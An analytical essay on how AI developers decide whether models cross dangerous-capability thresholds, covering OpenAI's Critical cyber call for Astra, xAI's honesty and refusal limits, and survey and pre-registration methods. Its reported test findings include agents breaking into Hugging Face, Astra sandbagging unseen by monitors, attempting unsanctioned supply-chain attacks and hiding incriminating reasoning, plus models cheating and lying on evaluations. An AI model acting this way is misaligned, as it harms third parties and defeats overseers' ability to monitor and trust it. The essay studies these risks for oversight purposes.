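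The critics' case is hard to test, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due. The promise did have one advantage over the roadmap, which is that everyone could have seen the company break its word if it had crossed a threshold and carried on. A company that misses a goal it never committed to can say that its priorities have changed. Karnofsky doubts that a broken promise would have alarmed anyone. No company has openly broken one in that way, so neither view has much evidence behind it.

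Both sides would disagree less if someone outside the company decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. A heavy consequence would then restrain the company without giving the people who decide a motive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky favours outside review and wants Anthropic to do it regularly, but he was wary of promising it early. A bad reviewer could do great damage, because the company can't easily rebut a claim about its secrets in public. Good reviewers are also hard to find, since many candidates are non-profits that have friends at Anthropic or may hope for donations from its staff.

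Version 3.0 required outside review only for models it calls highly capable, and the automated-research threshold reflects that definition. Anthropic must therefore bring in an outside reviewer only after deciding for itself that a model is about that capable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the right to request an outside review of the August report sooner, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

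## OpenAI's call that Astra had critical cyber capability

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared that Astra, a model it was about to release, had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework, for hacking. Testers can often find out within hours whether a model has a particular hacking ability.

### The written conditions

An exploit uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner hasn't allowed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human intervention, zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a general goal.

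Some of this is precise, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. But "many" could mean three systems or three hundred, and "hardened" is just as vague. Every major browser has defences that limit the damage from flaws its makers haven't found, while a bank may add further layers around the same browser and pay staff to watch for intruders. A committee could agree that a model had broken into a browser and still disagree about whether the browser was hardened.

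OpenAI's public summary is even looser. It describes a model that can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This leaves out the severity levels and replaces "without human intervention" with a weaker requirement. OpenAI was probably just simplifying, but a model could fit the summary without meeting the written condition.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

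OpenAI reached its first finding on the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests. The next day it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification.

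OpenAI acted on it anyway and began moving work on Astra into isolated environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the encryption of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

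Tightening controls when a critical capability cannot be ruled out puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is safe, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did. It is also an appropriate response to a weak warning, because isolating a model is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning it.

Because of this sequence, OpenAI's instruction to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards never took full effect. While the finding was preliminary, OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls. By the time the finding was final, it considered the safeguards ready. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the August controls were the specification the instruction required. Still, a company that chooses the date of its own finding could delay declaring that a model has crossed the threshold until doing so has little consequence. Nothing OpenAI has published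 suggests that it did this, and a company trying to hide a crossing would probably not have announced a possible one 25 days early.

### The evidence for Critical

The most quotable result was Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. ExploitBench is a public test of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Anthropic credits the test to Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The model sees a description of each flaw and the correction that fixed it, then tries to use the flaw to take control of the program. It gets five attempts at each flaw, and one full success earns full marks for that flaw.

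OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this score. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers, or close variants of them, were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw OpenAI had given it, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control.

Contamination raises scores, so it does less harm when a test is used to rule out a dangerous ability. It may stop a company from clearing a harmless model, but it won't help the company clear a dangerous one. It becomes a serious problem when a company treats a high score as proof that a model has an ability, as OpenAI needed to do here.

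OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and wrote far less text in doing so. It also found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers didn't know about. Astra can't have remembered these two, unlike the flaw it had used to make up for a failure on the old test.

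Even the second test doesn't measure the first condition, because every task starts from a flaw that somebody else has found. In the tests that came closest, OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety and checked the results but weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the model. Astra had the software's source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, helper copies that can work in parallel.

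After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control in under 12 hours. The browser test also shows that it can be difficult to judge whether a target is "hardened", since the specialists chose this one themselves and only later noticed that it was less protected than they had intended.

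OpenAI also hired the security firm Irregular for an outside assessment. Irregular tests models on real software and devices without planting any flaws. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on the main test, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a current mobile phone. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite, and Irregular concluded that it could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

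Irregular had also sorted the challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. It did better on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that specialists can't yet predict very well which challenges will be difficult for a model. A company that defined its threshold as "solves Hard challenges" would therefore still be relying on an imprecise term.

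OpenAI and Irregular may both be right, because their tests used different targets and conditions. Irregular, for example, kept its tests off the public internet. But a committee that wanted to leave Astra at High could have argued for it by quoting Irregular on hardened targets and adding that one browser and one operating system are not "many". OpenAI instead chose the reading that brought stricter requirements. Anthropic had done the opposite in May, when it narrowed its definition of help with novel weapons.

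OpenAI's commercial interests were more mixed than Anthropic's, though. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered defensive cybersecurity sales crucial to its income and that its new revenue chief had made them a top priority. Saying that a model can find flaws nobody else has found helps sell it to security teams, whereas a company can hardly advertise a model as good at making pathogens. OpenAI's call is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a company will rate its own model against its interests.

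### What the threshold delayed and what the break-in delayed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the break-in came only weeks before the threshold finding, and OpenAI slowed its work after both events. Its announcements of 18 August and 1 September make it possible to match most of the measures to one event or the other.

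| What OpenAI did | Reason it gives |
|---|---|
| Stopped running advanced models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
| Paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models | Mainly the break-in |
| Held back its largest training run until 28 August | Both, with no indication of how much each mattered |
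| Paused work on Astra that didn't meet the strictest security controls | The possible Critical rating |
| Monitored all of Astra's tool use, beyond training and testing | The possible Critical rating |
| Delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen and test protections | The possible Critical rating |

The two-week pause is the easiest to attribute to the wrong cause. On 18 August OpenAI listed it as part of a general slowdown, for which it gave both reasons. On 1 September it said more specifically that it had paused after the break-in to harden its training systems. The timing fits the 1 September account. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* mentions that OpenAI staff had told a security conference earlier in the week of 7 August that the company was already slowing its research to improve security.

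Apart from the pause, the threshold seems to have had only a modest effect on the release date. OpenAI reached its preliminary finding on 6 August and released Astra on 3 September, so the finding can't have delayed the release by more than four weeks. The threshold's effect inside the company is harder to measure. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new systems, but some of them would have had to move anyway because of the break-in.

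The break-in may also have made it easier for OpenAI to admit that Astra might have reached the threshold. OpenAI was already rebuilding its security when it found that Astra might be Critical, so part of what the framework required was under way. Karnofsky argued, about Anthropic, that assessors avoid a finding when they see no way to meet its requirements. OpenAI estimated that it could meet them within a month, and it made the finding. One case can't show which of these facts explains the other, particularly since OpenAI's agents had just hacked an outside party, which would have made it hard to insist that its next, stronger model was unremarkable.

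### Why hacking gives better feedback

Testers can hide a secret on a target computer and see whether the model retrieves it. They usually know within hours or days, and they can then repeat the test. If the model reports a new flaw, the people who maintain the software can check it, and they have no stake in how OpenAI rates the model. Researchers also keep publishing new flaws, so a company can replace a contaminated test every few months.

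With the browser, the experts could let Astra attempt very nearly what the written condition describes. OpenAI has no comparable test for Critical biology. In one of its biology tests, the model predicts how small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 0.60, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. Laboratory measurements show whether each prediction is right, but nobody knows whether a model that scored 0.60 could help an expert create a new pathogen, and nobody can responsibly find out by letting it try. OpenAI acknowledges that setting such a threshold is difficult.

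Automated research falls between the two. Staff can watch a model debug an experiment and see whether the experiment then runs, but Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which it can't observe.

Better feedback also makes expert opinion more trustworthy. A security researcher who thinks a flaw is exploitable finds out by trying to exploit it, often many times a year. That experience comes much closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition than a biological weapons specialist's does.

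The feedback is lopsided, however, because a working attack proves that the model can attack that browser, but a failure after 29 hours wouldn't have proved that it couldn't. It might have succeeded after 60 hours or with better tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study in which raising the limit on computing power changed how capable the models appeared. A model might also underperform deliberately, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests Astra could do so without the company's monitors noticing. This is a serious problem for showing that a model is below a threshold, but it's no reason to doubt OpenAI's finding, because a model can't fake an exploit that works on the official version of a browser.

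Models can cheat on artificial tests. The AI Security Institute, a government body, found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. To guard against this, ExploitGym counts a success only if a second AI model confirms that the first one used the intended flaw. So even on these tests, a person or another model has to judge how the model succeeded as well as whether it did.

### A check from outside

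In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published its tests of Astra on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's security design had been reviewed, and the network contained no deliberately planted way in. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run with no human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents these results as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

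The Zero Energy result is mainly evidence about the second condition, which OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests had covered less well. The people who produced it had no model to sell, and they decided for themselves how well protected the network should be, after consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Their decision is the closest thing yet to an independent interpretation of "hardened".

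GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate on this network were below 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would have been less than about 5% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). So the model is reliable on this network, but all 12 runs used the same one, and it could do worse on others.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first doesn't weaken a capability finding, because OpenAI's threshold concerns what the model could do if it didn't refuse. The other two matter more. Many people would say that a network without defenders isn't fully hardened, and these runs don't show how often Astra would have been caught. Even so, Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s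 hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The result makes it fairly unlikely that OpenAI's call was a false alarm. But a false alarm is less dangerous than a missed crossing, and when a company has declared a threshold crossed, an outside test can reveal only that it was too cautious. It is more important to check calls that a threshold has not been crossed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure gives some support to one of those. OpenAI had rated that model below Critical, and it couldn't take over a network that both Critical models took over every time. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, but few "not crossed" calls have had even that much outside support.

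The institute published its result almost three months after OpenAI released Astra, so the public could not use it to judge the decision at the time. OpenAI did have Irregular's findings before the release.

### Whether the safeguards were good enough

OpenAI could release a Critical model only if its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on whether the safeguards met this standard, based on an internal report that OpenAI published only in summary, and the company's leadership decided. The same people therefore judged both how dangerous the model was and whether they had made it safe enough to sell, and they had much better evidence for the first judgment than for the second.

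The safeguards stop most direct requests. The version for the general public completed 2.4% of requests to build demonstration exploits, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92%. But attackers will also try to trick the model. On a set of prompts written to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had ten different tricks and each independently had an 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked. The real chance should be lower, because the test left out the filters around the released model and because similar tricks tend to fail together. Still, the example shows why a high refusal rate is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a persistent attacker.

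Four outside firms tried to get past the complete set of safeguards, and none found a trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own testers found new tricks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. The results may differ because of the criteria, or because OpenAI's testers had more access and could see the model's private reasoning and the filters' rules. If access explains the difference, the outside firms' failure is only modestly reassuring.

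One success proves that a model can hack a browser, but its safeguards could still fail after any number of failed attacks. Testers who make little effort will underestimate what a model can do and overestimate its safeguards. Both mistakes favour an early release, but OpenAI had ruled out the first in its Astra capability finding because its testers had already drawn out the ability.

The safeguards also have to stop the model from attacking anyone on its own initiative. OpenAI gave its models tasks that were nearly impossible to solve honestly, alongside tempting security systems they weren't supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

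The caution was justified. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) reports that Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't specify what was off limits, but in only 2 of 500 when they prohibited internet access. So Astra seems to stay within stated limits much more reliably than unstated ones.

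OpenAI's remaining protection against such behaviour is monitoring the model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. The company disclosed this on the day of release but still judged the safeguards sufficient.

Real attacks won't settle the matter soon, because safeguards that work leave no record of what they prevented. An outside body could get better feedback by measuring how hard it is to defeat the safeguards. It could give several teams the public version of each new model and a fixed budget, then publish how many hours they needed to get a working exploit from the model. Before it has a model to release, a company could commit to a minimum number of hours.

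## Which findings carry over to AI threshold calls

An AI company can use most of the older methods for organising people's judgment, but hardly any of the statistical methods. Fitting a formula requires a long record of known outcomes, which no company has for catastrophic misuse. A company can still average separate opinions, since that requires only several people who know something about the model and make different mistakes.

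| Finding | What produces it | Condition it needs | Do threshold calls meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted formulas usually match or beat experts | Good weights, applied the same way every time | Many cases with known outcomes | No. Companies make few calls and rarely learn whether they were right | Does not carry over |
| Equal weights do nearly as well as fitted ones | Consistency | Scores that carry information and point the right way | Sometimes. New hacking tests usually do, but many biology tests are saturated | Carries over for ranking models, but can't place a threshold |
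| Fixing criteria early keeps standards steady | Nobody can pick the standard that suits the result | A criterion that people can apply in only one way | Yes for a fully specified experiment, no for most verbal thresholds | Carries over to tests better than to thresholds |
| Averaged independent ratings beat a single rater | Separate errors cancel | Informed raters whose errors differ | Partly. Colleagues share evidence and interests | Carries over, especially with outside raters |
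| Frequent overrides make decisions worse | People overrule the rule for weak reasons | A rule more accurate than the people overruling it | Unknown, because nobody has validated such a rule | Demand checkable reasons, but allow overrides |
| Automatic consequences bind the decision-maker | The decision-maker has no choice left | A measurement the decision-maker doesn't control | Rarely. The company usually does the measuring | Carries over for cheap safeguards. Costly ones need outside assessors |

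### Rules that need no outcomes

Under Dawes's guideline of 15 to 20 cases for each predictor, a company that wanted to fit a formula with five biology tests would need 75 to 100 models with known outcomes. At six models a year, collecting them would take 12 to 17 years, and the tests would saturate long before then. The company would also have almost no outcomes to fit the formula to.

It could instead use quick tests to predict something it will eventually learn, such as the result of a slow laboratory trial. The formula could then be checked against actual results within a year or so. But with only a handful of trials to learn from, equal weights would still be safer.

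Equal weights can only rank models, but sometimes a ranking is enough. If a company has decided that one of its models crossed a threshold, a later model that scores higher on every informative test should get at least the same safeguards. The company doesn't have to agree on weights, because any set of positive weights would rank the later model higher.

The same reasoning works in the other direction. If a company has correctly cleared one model, it can clear another that scores lower on every test. Anthropic used roughly this argument for Opus 4.8, but that model had outscored Mythos Preview on two biology tests, so a strict version of the rule would have required the fuller assessment.

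When tests disagree, somebody has to weigh them. A company could calculate an equal-weight total of the test results before its committee meets, then require a written explanation whenever the committee's conclusion contradicts the ranking based on that total. Even a fairly inaccurate total could be useful, since it only prompts an explanation.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Fixing criteria early seems to stop people from adjusting their standards to fit their beliefs. It is much less clear from the hiring and child-care experiments whether doing so also restrains people who want a particular result. The closest evidence on this second question comes from medicine, where researchers have often spent years on a treatment and companies hope to sell it.

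Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American government agency, funded all of them. In every trial published from 2000 onwards, the researchers had declared in advance, in a public registry, which outcome would decide whether the treatment worked. Researchers in the earlier trials had not done this.

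Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. From 2000 on, 2 of 25 did (8%). If the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 2,000 times.

Other things also changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin consider several. Placebo comparisons were about as common in the later trials (64%) as in the earlier ones (60%), so the later treatments did not have to beat stronger alternatives. Companies were still involved, contributing money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made success more likely. A shortage of promising new drugs also seems an unlikely explanation, because nearly all the treatments had already been through earlier studies.

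Two rival explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which left new treatments less room to help. The funding agency also became more involved, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had designed most of the early ones themselves. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so nobody can compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

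The later trials also tended to use different outcomes, but this doesn't seem to explain the drop. More than half of the early trials judged a treatment by a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. By a rough sorting, even among trials that counted events, about 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

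The most persuasive evidence comes from the registered trials, because changes over time can't explain it. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the one the researchers had declared. If the researchers had been free to lead with their best result, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, depending on whether the twelve included the two trials that succeeded on their declared outcome. That is almost the same as the success rate before 2000.

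Researchers can find a favorable outcome without fraud. If a treatment does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit by luck. Some of the twelve benefits may have been real, and the figures don't prove that the earlier researchers picked their outcomes after seeing the data. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the decline.

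A low success rate is also normal for very large trials. Of the 120 covered in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. That makes the 8% look less strange and adds to the suspicion about the earlier 57%.

There is moderate evidence that publicly declaring an outcome in advance restrains people with a stake in the answer, at least when an outside body also supervises them. The trial researchers had such supervision, and around the same time major medical journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance. An AI company that changes its own criteria faces no comparable outside check.

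### Why a death is easier to register than a capability

A drug trial might register "death from any cause within five years" as its main outcome. Researchers who want the drug to work will count the same number of deaths as researchers who don't. By contrast, if an AI company's threshold is whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist, the company has to decide what the specialist does, how good a replacement must be, and who should try working with the model.

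The trial also includes a comparison group, which receives a placebo or the usual treatment. A capability threshold needs a baseline too, but the company has to choose it. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic chose the best AI of 2023.

A pill also contains the same dose on the last day of a trial as on the first, whereas a model that fails a test in March may pass it in June because someone has written better software around it. Trials can keep using deaths as a measure, but a biology test stops being useful once models score near the maximum. A company that registers a particular test may have to replace it two models later, which gives the company another chance to choose one that suits it.

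In practice, companies should register their experiments and keep their thresholds as broad descriptions. Before testing a model, a company could file a plan with an outside body, specifying how many people will take part, what tools they will have, who will grade them and which score will count as crossing the threshold. It could amend the plan until someone sees the results. It should also report every test it registered, so that it can't leave out the ones that went badly.

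A heart trial can measure deaths directly, but a score in a laboratory exercise only indicates what an attacker might manage. Registering the exercise in advance makes it harder for researchers to pick a favorable measure after seeing the results, but it doesn't make the score a better indicator of the real danger.

### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, which makes the Grok models, came closer to a mechanical rule than most developers. Its framework of 20 August 2025 set two numerical limits for releasing a model (xAI, 2025), and a revised version that December kept both (xAI, 2025).

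The first limit allowed the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are questions about biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon. The second allowed it to give dishonest answers to fewer than half of the 1,000 questions in MASK, a public benchmark. In MASK, testers give the model a reason to lie, then ask it separately what it believes. The first answer counts as a lie if the model holds a consistent belief and the answer contradicts that belief.

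xAI departed from the honesty limit within six days. *xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025)*, dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. Its explanation was that the model was for coding and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result did not raise serious concerns. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit contained no exception for particular uses.

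xAI's reason is much easier to dispute than a broken leg. The same document acknowledges that people can use the model as a general-purpose chatbot. And dishonesty matters in coding too, since a coding agent that lies about what it has done could cause serious trouble.

Results for later models show how much a simple number can depend on the test's set-up. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. The model therefore passed with reasoning and failed without it, and the framework didn't specify which mode counted.

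Two months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gave rates of 49% and 46% for the model's two modes. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. So the 49% passed, but xAI couldn't be confident that the true rate was below 50%.

The limit on restricted queries had the same problem. The filter protecting Grok 4.1 missed 3% of plain biology questions, within the limit. When testers added text meant to trick the filter, it missed 20%, four times the limit. The second figure seems more relevant because people who want help with a weapon are likely to try tricks, but the framework left open which figure to use.

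### Whether the numbers measured the danger

Even a company that obeyed both limits would learn little about the risk of a catastrophe. The limit on restricted queries counts every question equally. A model can answer 4 out of 100 and still pass, even if those four answers are the ones a weapon-maker most needs.

The limit also doesn't account for how accurate the model's answers are. A model that answers most biology questions incorrectly might answer 10% of the questions and help nobody. Grok 4.1 scored 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the average expert, so even a few of its answers could matter. A limit tied to the hazard would become stricter as models became more accurate.

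The honesty limit is even less closely related to the danger. It measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, which has some bearing on whether people could trust a powerful AI system. But a model could tell the truth on 99% of the questions and still deceive its developers about something important, and the framework doesn't explain why lying almost half the time would be acceptable. The LessWrong post calls the thresholds "near-meaningless" and argues that complying with them is little evidence of safety. That seems right for the honesty limit but a little harsh for the biology limit, since blocking dangerous questions does make misuse harder.

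In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, the reviewers urge Anthropic to replace its verbal thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. xAI's experience suggests that choosing a numerical threshold is much easier than tying it to risk.

One advantage of the numbers was that anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that xAI had exceeded its own limit. Outsiders judging whether Anthropic's May 2026 rewording lowered its standards have to compare two paragraphs and argue about what they mean.

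xAI has since dropped both limits. Its framework that took effect on 30 June still refers to thresholds and risk tiers but gives no figures for them (xAI, 2026). The final decision now also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", much like OpenAI's. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published later, still cites this version of the framework.

xAI changed the honesty test as well. On a modified version of MASK, *xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026)* gives a dishonesty rate of 27%. By July, *xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026)* was reporting 0.67%, under a new way of grading that doesn't count a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The rate for Grok 4.6 was 1.90%. xAI now treats the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

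The new grading is reasonable, because playing a liar in a role-play isn't lying. But it means nobody can tell how much of the fall from 49% to under 1% came from more honest models. xAI could find out by regrading Grok 4.1's old answers. If the rate fell to about 2%, the old limit was mostly a limit on role-play, but if it stayed near 40%, the newer models are more honest. Any company that changes a test could publish its old models' results under both versions.

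### Consequences that only the company enforces

On paper, a model that exceeded either of xAI's limits was automatically barred from sale. But xAI set the limits, ran the tests and decided whether a bad result mattered. A mandatory minimum sentence binds a judge because a higher court can overturn a sentence below it, but nobody had that power over xAI's decision to release a model.

xAI's case also bears on whether the prospect of a visible breach would have held Anthropic to its promise to pause. xAI exceeded a published limit in its first week, and the limit clearly didn't restrain it. The stakes were much lower than in a pause, though. A company might break a minor promise about a coding model and still hesitate to break one about biological weapons.

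Companies can make low-burden safeguards automatic now, because they have little reason to avoid them. Anthropic added safeguards for Opus 4, and OpenAI for Astra, before either was sure that its model had crossed a threshold. A long pause should be automatic only if people outside the company make the threshold call.

Outside assessors would need a reason to avoid both approving dangerous models and stopping harmless ones. A reviewer who loses nothing by stopping a harmless model may stop too many.

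### What 16 answers can tell a company

Independent ratings are the easiest of the older methods for a company to adopt. Anthropic has already used a flawed version in its survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6. Five of them leaned towards yes at first, but Anthropic reported that none did after its selective follow-up.

Five of 16 is 31%. With so few people, the share of similar staff who would answer yes could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 59%.

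A survey of 16 staff could find none who think the model was ready, even if about one in six of all such staff think so. Suppose a share *p* of all such staff would say yes, and the company picks 16 of them at random. The chance that all 16 say no is (1 − *p*)^16. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%, so the 95% upper bound on the share is 17%.

That share differs from the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If every member of staff put the probability at 40%, the share of yes answers would be zero.

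If a company surveyed 1,000 staff and all of them said no, the upper bound on the share who would say yes would fall to 0.3%, but the model would be as capable as before. All 1,000 could be wrong if they had seen the same unrepresentative demonstrations. The bound describes uncertainty about what other staff would say, and surveying more of them doesn't correct errors they share.

### A better survey

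A redesigned survey would begin with a plain title and a question with a definite answer, such as "Within three months, will this model be able to do a newly hired researcher's job for four weeks, to a standard the team leader would accept?" The form should not reveal which answer the company expects or which safeguards depend on the answer. A separate question should ask whether the model can already do the job, because the original survey put current ability and a forecast on the same scale.

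Each person then gives a private estimate from 0% to 100% before discussing it with anyone. This replaces the coarse answer scale that METR criticised and keeps the estimates independent.

The company has to decide how it will combine the estimates before it sees them. Suppose the 16 estimates, in per cent, are 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 55, 60, 70, 90 and 95. The average is about 30% and the median is 12.5%. If the company had promised to act at 20%, it could get whichever result it wanted by picking the average or the median after seeing the estimates.

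The average is a better choice here than the median. The median would stay at 12.5% even if the five most worried people were certain, and they might be the only ones who had seen the model at its best. But one or two people can move the average a long way with extreme answers, so the company should publish the whole list with names removed.

It should also decide in advance what action each result will trigger. In the invented bioterrorism example, an average of 30% would be more than enough to trigger the filter but too low to trigger the year-long pause.

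If some answers look confused, everyone gets the same clarification and may revise their estimate once. The company uses the revised answers and publishes them alongside the originals. If it has time to interview only a few people, it should choose them at random.

Half of the raters should come from outside the company, partly because outsiders have less to lose from a delay and partly because colleagues' errors may be correlated. Suppose a typical person's estimate is off by 20 percentage points, and half the variance comes from something colleagues share, such as the same demonstrations or the same hopes for the product. The total variance is 20², or 400, so the shared and individual parts are 200 each.

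- With 16 colleagues, averaging divides the individual part by 16 but leaves the shared part alone. The variance is 200 + 12.5, and the typical error is about 15 points.
- With eight colleagues and eight outsiders, each group's average has a variance of 200 + 25, or 225. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, averaging the groups halves this to 112.5, and the typical error is about 11 points.

Adding more colleagues would hardly help. Even 1,000 of them would have a typical error of 14 points, more than the mixed group of 16 people. The benefit of mixing insiders and outsiders would be smaller if they read the same reports and made some of the same mistakes.

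Outsiders know less about the work, so they would need perhaps a week with the model and a chance to watch staff use it. They should give their estimates before seeing anyone else's. The company could publish the two groups' averages both separately and combined, because a large gap between them would be worth investigating whichever group is right.

Finally, the company can check the answers after three months. With only one question per model, it would take years to learn whose estimates are good, so the survey should include about ten smaller forecasts, such as whether the model will finish a particular week-long project without help. At four models a year, someone who answered every survey would have about 40 scored forecasts after a year, enough to notice if they keep giving a 5% chance to things that then happen.

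The same design would work for biological weapons thresholds, but the company would get less feedback. It could score forecasts about laboratory exercises, but it would never learn whether its raters were right about the threshold itself. It also couldn't determine from any average of their estimates whether it had put the threshold in the right place.
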